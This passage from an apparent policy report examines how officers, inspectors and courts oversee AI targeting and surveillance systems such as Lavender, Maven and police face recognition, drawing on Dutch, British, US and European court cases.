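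Grief may have led some people to rely on the software. B., who like everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His reasoning has some merit, since a grieving reviewer is a poor safeguard, but software trained on a loose definition of the enemy does not correct for the anger of the people who set its threshold.

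Survey behaviour is harder to assess because the published results do not measure whether soldiers answered more cautiously for researchers. The testimony has its own bias, because officers who thought the system worked well had less reason to call a journalist. Accounts from six officers and about a dozen other insiders are enough to establish that something happened, but not how often.

Orders and preset limits are the best explanation, because they would produce these approvals whatever the officers thought. The army could test this by using its own records to compare rejection rates and decision times for targets chosen by Lavender and those chosen by human analysts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

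### Maven in the war with Iran

Reporters have established that the United States used targeting AI on a very large scale in Iran, but they have established little about how officers checked its output. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it long-term standing in the military. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. That total does not show how many of the targets the software proposed.

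Kahn and colleagues report that Maven gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. Before the war, an American unit using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with only 20 people, where the earlier cell had a support staff of more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 presumably did routine work that is no longer needed, but some were in a position to notice that a building on the target list had become a school.

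The public does not know whether anyone was in that position before the strike on the school in Minab. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said militaries use the systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. No American equivalent of B. has publicly described a shift spent reviewing Maven's proposals.

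*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to reconstruct a 2019 attack in the Syrian village of Barisha. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, with most of their surveillance trained on it. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press.

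The software seems to have been right, since there was a vehicle. The commander had to judge, under pressure and with little information, whether it was a threat. Without the alert, he might never have faced the question. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book.

The US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. The officer who led its integration described the country to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Shabibi's analysis found that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the software reduced harm. The military has kept secret which strikes used Maven, so the increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them.

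### Armed drones in Libya, Ethiopia and the Sahel

Militaries under much weaker civilian control also carry out air strikes, mostly with imported drones, but the evidence that they use targeting AI is thin. The best-known claim concerns Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the weapons used against retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that any Kargu-2 chose its own target in Libya or killed anyone while doing so, although many headlines announced the first killing by an autonomous robot. The manufacturer said the drone could not attack without an operator's command.

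In Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso, the evidence of civilian deaths is much stronger than the evidence that AI was used. Government drones have struck a camp for displaced people in Ethiopia's Tigray region and crowded markets in the Sahel. The armed drones these governments are known to have bought from Turkey and China are flown remotely by a crew that watches a video feed and releases the weapon. Software may help the camera follow a moving truck, but the crew or its commander still chooses the target. No public evidence shows that a system like Lavender drew up the target lists.

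These governments could be using such a system without outsiders knowing. Describing military technology without the government's approval is a crime in Israel, and the officers who described Lavender did so anonymously. They also had a local magazine willing to print their accounts. A drone operator in Mali, where the junta has suspended several news outlets, would find it much harder to get an account published.

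## Official audits: what inspectors find when they have access

Official inspectors have a legal right to see the files and can return to check whether anything has changed, unlike the soldiers who could describe Lavender to reporters only anonymously. The Netherlands and Britain are among the few countries whose inspectors can search the intelligence services' own computer systems, and the Dutch inspectors publish unusually full accounts of their work.

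### Approval first, inspection afterwards: the Dutch pair

Two Dutch bodies oversee the AIVD, the general intelligence service, and the MIVD, its military counterpart. The TIB, a committee of three, decides whether the services may use intrusive powers such as hacking a computer or tapping a phone. The CTIVD, a review committee, checks how they use these powers and the resulting data.

A service first asks the responsible minister for permission. If the minister agrees, the TIB reviews the decision, and the service normally has to wait for the result. Two TIB members have long judicial experience and the third is a technical expert. They check that the power is necessary, the intrusion is proportionate, no milder method would do, the service has targeted the power as narrowly as it can, and the request meets the law's formal requirements. If the request fails any of these tests, the service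 may not go ahead.

In 2025 the TIB assessed 4,615 requests and rejected 206, or 4.5%. The services won approval for nearly 70% of the rejected requests after correcting and resubmitting them, sometimes by using the power on fewer people. The other 60, about one a week, stayed rejected. Some rejections were for carelessness, such as missing information. Others concerned "non-targets", people who pose no threat but may hold information about someone who does.

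A low rejection rate can result from careful requests or lenient reviewers. If the three members considered every request together and did nothing else on 250 working days a year, they would have about 26 minutes for each. This may be enough, because their staff prepare the cases and many requests are renewals. The revised requests are better evidence that the review matters, because in those cases the services gave something up.

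The TIB rules on collecting data, and the CTIVD examines what happens to the data afterwards, including any automated analysis. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, the CTIVD has direct access to all the services' relevant information and systems. Employees must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. It can enter any site without permission, except a private home, and it chooses its own investigations. It has 30 people and about €4 million a year, while the TIB has 17 people and €2.15 million.

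Enforcement is the weak point. Outside a few subjects covered by a temporary 2024 law, the CTIVD's supervisors can only make recommendations, though its separate complaints department can issue binding orders.

### What the Dutch inspectors changed

The complaints department has issued one binding order, which told the services in 2022 to destroy five bulk datasets after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. A bulk dataset is a large collection of data, mostly about people the services are not investigating and never will. The ruling appears in a civil servant's memo published with *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), the Dutch ministers' reply to a CTIVD report.

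People in such datasets can hardly complain, because they don't know they are in them. The CTIVD received 69 complaints in 2025, some from people who suspected that the AIVD was using its powers against them. The AIVD often tells such people only that they may assume it is not doing so if they know they are doing nothing to endanger national security. This is the "fire alarm" problem described earlier, and it is why inspectors also need to look for problems without waiting for complaints.

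The CTIVD's investigation of bulk data, which began in September 2024, was a patrol of this kind. It found that the services kept inadequate records of which employees had seen which data, and had missed some of the periodic reviews that decide whether to delete a dataset. The CTIVD made 13 recommendations, and the ministers accepted 12 at least in part. By the time the ministers replied in July 2026, the services had completed the overdue reviews and agreed to stop treating a dataset as publicly accessible when they could not establish whether it ever had been.

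The ministers rejected the recommendation that matters most for AI. The CTIVD wanted a procedure for deciding when to assess several datasets together, since analysts can combine what they find in each. The ministers objected that even barely intrusive datasets would then very probably fall under stricter rules. That would be a real drawback, but software can make unremarkable records revealing by joining them, so assessing each dataset alone will increasingly understate the intrusion.

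According to Bits of Freedom's *The intelligence services want more power* (2026), the investigation shows that the services used the data without permission to build computer models, apparently to develop AI for collecting and analysing more data. The ministers' reply doesn't mention AI models, but it concedes that the services had no legal basis for exempting some datasets, including test data, from the bulk data rules. Bits of Freedom has long opposed the services in this dispute, and its claim about AI is an inference.

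Inspectors got a faster result on urgent operations. A minister can approve these orally, as long as the service promptly sends the TIB a written request. In July 2024 the two bodies complained that the AIVD had failed to do this in most cases over the previous six months. In 2025 the TIB received most urgent requests promptly, and urgent requests fell from 4.8% to 2.9% of all requests.

In the Netherlands, a recommendation has led to little. The oversight body, the CTIVD, told the intelligence services in December 2023 that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies were unlawful. The ministers disagreed, and the CTIVD wrote to parliament in February 2025. The services later promised policy rules for early 2026, more than two years after the first warning.

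The TIB can also be accommodating. In one case it expected to reject the renewal of an operation that had been running for years, so it suggested that the service apply under a different law, and then approved that application at once. The TIB says it wanted to avoid an interruption that could harm national security. The result may have been lawful and sensible, but a reviewer who helps an applicant find the right legal basis is no longer very independent of the applicant.

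### Britain's judicial commissioners

Britain puts approval and inspection in one office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). Its judicial commissioners are serving or retired senior judges. Under the "double lock", an interception warrant signed by a minister has no force until a judge approves it. According to *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth and Wetzling, 2019), a study for the German think tank now called interface, inspectors can then search the system through which analysts at MI5, the domestic intelligence service, apply to use bulk communications data. They can draw random samples or call up every application containing the word "journalist". A panel of outside technologists advises the office.

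In the best-known British finding, the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, concluded in 2019 that MI5 had been keeping intercepted material on a computer system without proper control over copying and deletion. He called this unlawful and said his office would need more than the usual assurance before approving further warrants involving that system. MI5 then had to repair the system. However, Fulford learned of the fault because MI5 reported it, after some of its staff had known about it for years. During that time, judges had approved warrants on the understanding that MI5 was handling the material properly.

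### How an inspector can test an AI system

Inspectors usually start with the logs, the automatic records of who searched for what and when. The head of the Danish oversight board's secretariat told Vieth and Wetzling that overseers must first check that the logs are complete and correct. A log that records only "file changed", without a name or time, is nearly useless. Inspectors can examine the logs on the service's live system, which is more up to date, or take a copy, which nobody can alter afterwards.

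Inspectors then look for odd patterns, such as one analyst making far more searches than colleagues do. No one can do this by hand, since the FBI alone made about 3.1 million searches relating to Americans in 2017. Automatic alerts help, but they give inspectors the same base-rate problem as the service. Suppose one search in 1,000 is improper, and the alert program catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about one alert in twelve will point to an improper search. But a false alert here leads to a conversation with an analyst rather than an arrest. Some software can also replay the analyst's searches in order, which may reveal an innocent explanation.

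Next, the inspector searches for data that should not be there. If the law requires a service to remove citizens' calls from a foreign intelligence database, a short program can search for phone numbers with the country's own dialling code. It can also search for a list of numbers belonging to people with special protection, such as lawyers. The inspector does not have to tell the service which numbers are on the list.

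Data shared with foreign partners needs a different check. Dutch services already write an assessment of each partner's risks. Vieth and Wetzling suggest recording the risk level as a tag in the computer system, so that inspectors receive an alert when data goes to a high-risk partner. Once a service has shared data, it no longer controls it, and inspectors can't track it because their powers end at the border.

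These checks test how people handle data. To test the software itself, an inspector can re-run a random sample of old flags with the original software version and data. If the new scores differ from the old ones, the service's records are unreliable. If they match, the inspector can change one detail that should not matter, such as a birthplace, and see whether the score changes. Investigators who have not seen the score should then judge each case from the evidence. If they find that 20 of 200 flags were right, the true share of correct flags is probably between 7% and 15%, which is enough to show that most flags are wrong.

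Missed suspects are harder to find by sampling. In the earlier illustration, the software missed 100 suspects among nearly ten million people it had not flagged, so a sample of 200 would almost certainly contain none. A better test is to feed in records of known past cases and count how many the software flags.

The last test uses the officers' override rate, which is the share of flags they reject. Services could easily calculate it, but it means little without the results of the re-run. The table shows three imaginary units that each reviewed 200 flags, half of which independent investigators found to be wrong.

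| Unit | Override rate | Wrong flags rejected | Right flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| B | 50% | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| C | 2% | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

Unit A's review works, Unit B's decisions are no better than chance, and Unit C approves nearly everything. Override rates alone would make A and B look equally careful. The logs would also help, because they record how long each officer spent on a flag. The inspector should also follow a sample of rejected flags to find out whether another unit acted on them anyway, which would mean that officers can't stop action by rejecting a flag. In a stricter test, the inspector would add flags about fictitious people to the queue, with evidence that clears them, and count how many the officers reject.

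These tests assume that the inspector and the service agree on whom the service should be looking for. An inspector in Xinjiang who accepted the government's definition of an extremist could run them all and report excellent results.

### Gaps in well-inspected countries

Even where civilian control is strong, inspectors have only recently turned to AI. The CTIVD announced in September 2025 that it would examine how the Dutch services use AI and automated data analysis. It planned to make an overview and estimate the risks to citizens before deciding whether to judge the legality of particular uses. That December, Canada's overseer, NSIRA, listed a similar project as in progress, its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). Vieth and Wetzling had already written in 2019 that machine learning was coming into use for intelligence analysis.

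Inspectors can also enforce only existing law. In November 2026 Privacy International reported that British agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, the main surveillance statute, leaves serious gaps for AI. The group relied partly on assumptions drawn from other countries, so its account of what the agencies do is weaker than its reading of the law. If that reading is right, a commissioner could thoroughly examine an unfair profiling tool and have no legal ground to object to it.

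Inspectors may also have a legal right of access that they cannot fully use. By law, the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies has "direct access" to all the information the office needs. Yet the inspector general's *Semiannual Report* for the six months to March 2026 says the office has no technical means of reaching most records outside the headquarters of the Director of National Intelligence. The office must often request records from units that may be close to the people under investigation, or even led by them, which creates opportunities for concealment. Even so, the office reports that its earlier work on AI led Congress to include several AI provisions in the 2026 intelligence authorisation law.

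### How quickly a government can disable its inspectors

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has five seats, reviews American counterterrorism programmes. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, two of its Democratic members received emails asking them to resign within two days. They refused, and the White House dismissed them along with a third Democrat, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). That left one member, too few for the board to act.

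The board had never been powerful, although Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written under the previous president, praised its access to classified documents and its reports on mass surveillance. It could only make recommendations, and at the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of them a technologist. Only its chair worked full time, and vacancies had often stopped its work.

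The two members sued. In May a federal judge, Reggie Walton, ruled the dismissals illegal and ordered the government to reinstate them. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court, suspended his order, which left the dismissals in effect. In October, about seven months into the litigation, it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the president's power to dismiss members of another agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

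Dutch, British and American experience suggests that inspectors need at least five things. They need access, or they see only what the service chooses to show them, and logs, or they cannot reconstruct who did what. They need technical staff who can re-run a model or notice that a log is incomplete. They need secure tenure so that they can report bad news, and the power to stop a practice even when a minister disagrees. The table gives a rough estimate of how fast a hostile government could remove each one.

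| What the inspector needs | How a government could remove it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure tenure | Dismiss members or leave seats empty | Days |
| Access | Cancel clearances and accounts, or answer slowly | Days |
| Logs | Record less detail | Days or weeks |
| Technical staff | Block hiring, money or office space | Months |
| Power to stop a practice | Change the law | Months or years |

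Inspectors can lose access as quickly as they can lose their post, because the head of the service may control their security clearance. South Africa's inspector-general lost access this way in 2018. Logs can be weakened quickly but take a long time to rebuild. The Dutch ministers support improving theirs, but expect it to take a long and sustained effort.

Some of these losses happen without any hostility. The Dutch government promised the CTIVD ten more posts in 2022, but the committee could not fill them all until 2025 because it lacked office space. Its complaints department could not make decisions for part of 2025 because one member had left. The TIB has three deputy members who can stand in, a simple safeguard against the same problem. A law could also let members stay in office until their successors arrive, so that a government would gain nothing by leaving seats empty.

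The power to stop a practice is the hardest to remove, but its value depends on what happens when the oversight committee has no members. A service that needs approval before it acts is blocked until the committee is filled, while one that is only inspected afterwards can carry on. Prior approval is therefore safer against a hostile government, provided that ministers cannot avoid it by calling every case urgent.

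The Netherlands plans to merge the TIB and the CTIVD, probably in 2028. Both bodies support the merger and want the new overseer to have binding powers. A single overseer could follow data from the first request to the final use, but a future government would have only one set of members to replace instead of two.

### What published audits leave out

Published audits come mostly from countries that permit them. The TIB's 206 rejections therefore help track the Dutch services over time, but they are nearly useless for ranking those services against ones that nobody inspects.

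Even permitted audits are partly secret. The CTIVD shared one of its 2025 reports, on the AIVD's conduct towards a man named Nissi, only with a parliamentary committee. The TIB's annual report has a secret annex, and the American inspector general keeps the details of the delays in a classified version. Dutch ministers and services also comment on drafts before publication, and the services can identify passages that must stay secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the secret findings are worse than the published ones.

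The inspectors' remit also limits the evidence. The CTIVD judges whether the services act lawfully and leaves their effectiveness to others, so its published findings deal with permissions, logs and deletion dates. Some of the best-inspected intelligence services in the world have published no more about operator review than the Israeli army has. None of the Dutch or British findings described here gives the share of flags that were wrong or the number that officers rejected.

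Inspectors with access can also miss things. Loch Johnson worked on the US Senate's 1975 investigation of the intelligence agencies. In his foreword to *Intelligence Oversight in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Bozhinovski, Chambart and colleagues), he recalls that the CIA later tortured terrorism suspects without the knowledge of the congressional oversight committees. The public learned from a leak in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

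## Law and court rulings: what they require and whether states obey

A parliament can repeal the law that gives an inspector access to files, and a president can dismiss the inspector, but no single government can abolish an international court. It can, however, leave the court or ignore its rulings. Two international courts have ruled on secret surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights judges cases against about 20 Latin American and Caribbean states. Neither court has jurisdiction over China, Myanmar, Israel or the United States.

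### The tests for secret surveillance

The European Court of Human Rights judges surveillance under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may cite national security to justify surveillance, but it must still satisfy the court that its law is clear and the surveillance is necessary.

The court explained this most fully in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov, a publisher in St Petersburg, complained that phone companies had to install equipment that let the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, listen to any call. He could not prove that it had listened to his. The court heard the case anyway, because the law exposed every phone user to surveillance and Russia offered no effective way to find out who had been monitored. The ruling partly fixes the "fire alarm" model of oversight, since a person can challenge a secret system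 without first discovering that it has targeted him.

Zakharov won. Together with *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) and *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), his case gives four tests.

| Test | What the court looks for | How a state failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent authorisation | Somebody independent of the government approves the surveillance and can check the grounds for it | Russian judges did not see the informers' material behind a request. British ministers signed the warrants for bulk interception |
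| Inspection with access | Independent overseers can see the secret files and act on what they find | Russian law barred the FSB's equipment from logging interceptions |
| Notification | The service tells people afterwards, once this no longer endangers its work | Bulgaria's overseers told only people whose surveillance they considered unlawful |
| Effective remedy | People can complain to a body able to examine the secret evidence | Russian remedies helped only people who already had proof of an interception |

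The European Court of Human Rights looks at practice as well as law. Bulgaria lost its case even though its law required a judge's approval. Its judges approved requests without giving proper reasons, and a first warrant on national security grounds could last two years. Strasbourg Observers (2026), a legal blog, calls this judicial review "pro forma". A court order without reasons provides about as little oversight as an officer clicking "approve" without giving any.

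The British case is the closest to the AI systems in this report because it concerned software that filters communications in bulk. The court allowed such filtering but required safeguards at every stage. It found that Britain had no independent approval at the outset, did not describe the kinds of search terms in its warrant applications, and let analysts use terms linked to a named person without internal approval. The court also relaxed the test of whether people are notified of surveillance, since a service cannot sensibly write to everyone whose data passes through a cable. A state can instead provide a tribunal that anyone may apply to without proof that they were monitored.

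The judges reasoned that the intrusion grows as the process moves from automatic filtering to an analyst reading someone's messages. That reasoning suited keyword searches but fits language models badly, because a model that summarises every conversation and scores the speaker has done the analyst's work before any human looks. A court that still treats the automatic stage as the least intrusive could place its strongest safeguards after the most important decision has been made.

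### A cardboard figure and a lawyers' collective

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police from the underground's anti-extremism unit found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel. Within three days they had his name and address, and on 30 August they arrested him at a station, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. It reasoned that a lone demonstrator must give advance notice of a "quickly (de)assembled object", and that the cardboard figure was one because it had a prop.

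No police document in Glukhin's case mentioned face recognition, but he said officers had told him that cameras in the underground identified him. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, found the same in other protesters' files, where reports stated only that an officer had "identified" someone. The court still accepted that the police had used the software, because Russian law did not require them to record its use, so Glukhin would have struggled to prove it, and nobody offered another explanation for how they had identified him so quickly. Without that inference, a police force could defeat any such complaint by keeping no records.

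In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression (press release, *Use of facial-recognition technology breached rights of Moscow underground protestor*, 2023). It held that police face recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially for live use, and that no "pressing social need" justified using it in his case. Cocito (2024) emphasises in a commentary, *Glukhin v. Russia*, that the court did not outlaw the technology.

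An operator's review of the match would not have helped Glukhin, since the software apparently found the right man. He needed someone with the authority to refuse to search for a man with a cardboard figure. By September 2020, all of Moscow's cameras, about 175,000, had live face recognition.

In October 2023 the Inter-American Court decided *CAJAR v. Colombia*, a case about surveillance of CAJAR, a collective of human rights lawyers in Bogotá. For years Colombian intelligence agencies tapped the lawyers' phones, read their emails, followed them and kept files on their families. The most notorious agency was the DAS, which reported to the president. Some of the information reached paramilitary groups while the lawyers were receiving death threats, and several members had to leave the country.

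The court required a judge's prior approval for intrusive methods, which is stricter than the European requirement of approval by somebody independent of the government. It also required an independent civilian body to supervise the services. Its most original step was to recognise a separate right to "informational self-determination", which lets people find out what the state holds about them and have it corrected or deleted, within limits. They can ask without waiting for the service to notify them. Someone whom software has flagged because of a pattern of phone calls would have a chance to see the calls and explain them. The service could still claim secrecy, and an honest overseer would then have to judge that claim.

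### What the AI rules add, and whom they leave out

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals directly with review by the officer using the system, which the courts' tests barely cover. Suppliers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, reject it and stop the system. Pfeffer (2026) concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that the data-analysis tools German police use will normally count as high-risk.

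Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will achieve much. The duty falls on the supplier, who controls the interface, while many causes of the bias lie with the agency, which sets the workload and the incentives. Under Article 26, the agency must choose reviewers with the necessary competence. Enforcement is also difficult, since showing that a reviewer trusted the machine too much usually requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would improve the interface but leave the agency's incentives unchanged.

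The strictest rule in Article 14 covers software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The table roughly estimates the possible effect of a second reviewer, using the earlier illustration of 99,990 innocent people and 900 real suspects. It assumes that each reviewer follows 8.3% of wrong flags, the rate at which the West Point cadets followed wrong advice, and mistakenly clears one suspect in ten.

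| | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people still on the list | 8,300 | 690 |
| Real suspects still on the list | 810 | 729 |
| Chance that a remaining name is a suspect | 9% | 51% |

The improvement is large because the two reviewers' error rates are multiplied together. It shrinks quickly if the second reviewer sees the first's decision or if both rely on the same misleading evidence, so the word "separately" in the Act matters a good deal. The rule would not apply to this illustration, which involves threat scores rather than face matching.

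The rule does not apply to police, border, migration and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers a second check disproportionate. These authorities are the obvious users of such software, and their mistakes can lead to arrests. A government that finds the check inconvenient can therefore pass a law exempting the agencies where it would do the most good.

Article 5 of the Act is tougher on policing like Moscow's. It bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or tracing suspects in serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve the use beforehand. This ban has applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to follow in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. The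 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to police systems and the second to AI built into regulated products. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The EU AI Act's rules do not cover the intelligence services, because Article 2 excludes systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, also excludes national defence. It does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though it expects those activities to respect human rights law. Israel and the United States were among the first to sign, but the treaty gives them no duties concerning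 software like Lavender or Maven.

Defenders of these exclusions can argue, probably correctly, that EU governments never gave the Union power over national security, so a broader Act might not have passed or survived in court. But the exclusions also give governments a reason to classify more of their activities as national security. In Glukhin's case, an anti-extremism unit spent two weeks collecting camera footage of his protest with a cardboard figure, relying on a law whose aims include Russia's military and ecological security. The European Convention is better protected against this because governments can offer national security only as a justification, which judges can reject.

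### How far states have obeyed

A committee of the member governments supervises how states carry out the European court's rulings. It cannot impose fines, but in an extreme case it can ask the court to declare that a state has disobeyed, as it did over Osman Kavala, a Turkish philanthropist whose detention the court had found unjustified. The judgment on his detention became final in May 2020 and was still on the committee's agenda in March 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Cases examined at 1553rd meeting (HR) from 9 to 11 March 2026* (2026).

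Bulgaria has the longest record on surveillance. Mihail Ekimdzhiev, a lawyer, and a human rights association complained in 2000 and won in 2007. The Council of Europe closed the case by resolution in September 2023, more than 15 years after the judgment became final. It credited Bulgaria with creating a domestic court remedy, arrangements for independent oversight and a stronger framework for judicial approval. Novinite, a Bulgarian news site, traces the national oversight bureau to this first judgment.

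By then Ekimdzhiev, a colleague and two associations had brought the second case, and the court had found in 2022 that the reformed system still lacked the minimum safeguards in practice. The committee was still supervising that judgment in March 2026. Twenty-six years after the first complaint, Bulgaria has built most of the institutions the court asked for, but they do not yet work as the court intended.

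The bureau catches some abuses. BTA's *Inspection Finds Special Surveillance Measures Documents Not Destroyed as Required* reports that the bureau's inspectors visited an Interior Ministry unit and found a case file containing surveillance results that the unit should have destroyed. The bureau told the ministry's leadership and planned to inform prosecutors. The finding is small, and without the 2007 judgment there might have been no inspectors to make it. The bureau's independence is less certain. Another European Court of Human Rights case against Bulgaria records that the man who headed the bureau from 2013 to 2018 was caretaker interior minister by mid-2021, in charge of some of the people he had inspected. This does not prove bias, but inspectors who may later run a ministry have a reason not to offend it.

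The ruling's effect in Britain is harder to determine. Campaigners complained in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance, but the court did not rule until 2021. By then Parliament had fixed the worst fault with a 2016 law that introduced the "double lock", which requires both a minister and a judge to approve warrants. The leaks, official reviews and domestic lawsuits all contributed to that law. A 2023 change is easier to attribute to the ruling. The court had also found too little protection for journalists, and the government amended the law to require the commissioner's approval before analysts search bulk material for journalists' confidential information.

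Colombia presents the same problem of timing, because it disbanded the DAS in 2011 after a wiretapping scandal, 12 years before the CAJAR judgment. The judgment added orders to change the intelligence law, open the files to the people in them and investigate those responsible. The Inter-American Court supervises compliance with its own rulings, and in other cases it has found that states pay compensation much more readily than they prosecute their officials. The parties received the judgment only in March 2024, which is recent compared with the Bulgarian case.

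Overall compliance counts make governments look more obedient than they are. The first Bulgarian case now counts as closed, but the resolution that closed it moved the unresolved questions to the newer case. A state can also reduce its total of open cases by paying compensation in many similar ones without changing the law that produced them. For secret surveillance, a more useful test is whether a judge now refuses requests or an inspector now opens files.

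### Russia after its expulsion

Russia never meaningfully carried out the Zakharov ruling. In the month of the judgment, its parliament empowered the Constitutional Court to declare Strasbourg rulings unenforceable. Seven months later it expanded surveillance with a law requiring phone and internet companies to store the content of people's communications for up to six months, where the security services could obtain it.

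The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Convention ceased to bind it on 16 September. The court could still rule on earlier events, so it was able to decide Glukhin's case in 2023. By then the Russian government had stopped writing to the court. A Russian law of June 2022 also barred enforcement of any judgment that became final after 15 March 2022, including Glukhin's, which became final in October 2023.

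The committee has continued to examine such cases. Its March 2026 agenda included seven Russian judgments, mostly about free expression, all of which became final after Russia left. These decisions keep a public record that a different Russian government might one day honour, but they do not help a person whom cameras identify in Moscow today, who cannot complain to Strasbourg. Expulsion, the Council of Europe's most severe penalty, therefore partly harmed the people the court existed to protect. They lost an independent body that examined their evidence and, while Russia was still paying, usually secured them compensation, although it had never been an effective check on the FSB.

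### What other people do with a ruling

The Glukhin judgment led to no known change in Russia, but lawyers elsewhere have used it from the start. The Ukrainian Judiciary's summary, *In the case of GLUKHIN v. russia (no. 11519/20)* (2023), treats live face recognition without legal safeguards as a violation of the Convention. In *European Court of Human Rights*, ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation that had intervened in the case, cited the ruling alongside its call for a moratorium on biometric technology. The ruling does not require a moratorium, but it gave the group an official finding that police had misused the software, where before it had only its own allegation.

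The European Court of Human Rights also extends its earlier surveillance rulings to new situations. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it relied on Zakharov's case to condemn Russia's data-storage law and a demand that Telegram help decrypt messages. Opponents of an EU proposal to scan private messages soon used that judgment. In 2026 the court applied the tests from the Zakharov and Ekimdzhiev cases to Bulgarian rules that let the head of the national security agency place undercover staff in private organisations, although neither case had concerned human agents in campaign groups. Applying those tests to flags from AI would be a smaller step.

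This second effect can survive even if the losing government ignores the ruling completely. It does need an institution that will take the argument seriously, such as a domestic court willing to hear it or a parliament worried that its own country will lose the next case. South Africa's Constitutional Court, which struck down parts of the country's interception law in 2021, has the power to act on such arguments. Lawyers in Russia had the judgment but no domestic court that would act on it.

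### A detective in Kentucky

Most of these rulings bind a state, which must then change how its officers behave. Courts in the United States can also let a victim sue the officer. In November 2026, federal judge Chad Meredith of Kentucky refused to dismiss a claim against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

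The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, went to jail in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. He says Kilmer relied on the match alone. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied Kilmer, at this stage, qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

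The ruling is preliminary, and other federal courts need not follow it. The judge had to assume that Osorio's account was true, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Still, the ruling is the closest thing yet to personal liability for operator review. In the reviewer model, it raises *F*, what an officer stands to lose by harming an innocent person. The increase is smaller than it seems, because American cities usually pay damages on their officers' behalf. But a detective still has to go through the lawsuit, and a city that pays may train its detectives better.

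A written rule had not been enough, and the court added a possible consequence for ignoring it. Osorio's complaint states that the Florence police already treated face matches only as leads. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police departments a model policy with the same principle, that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause.

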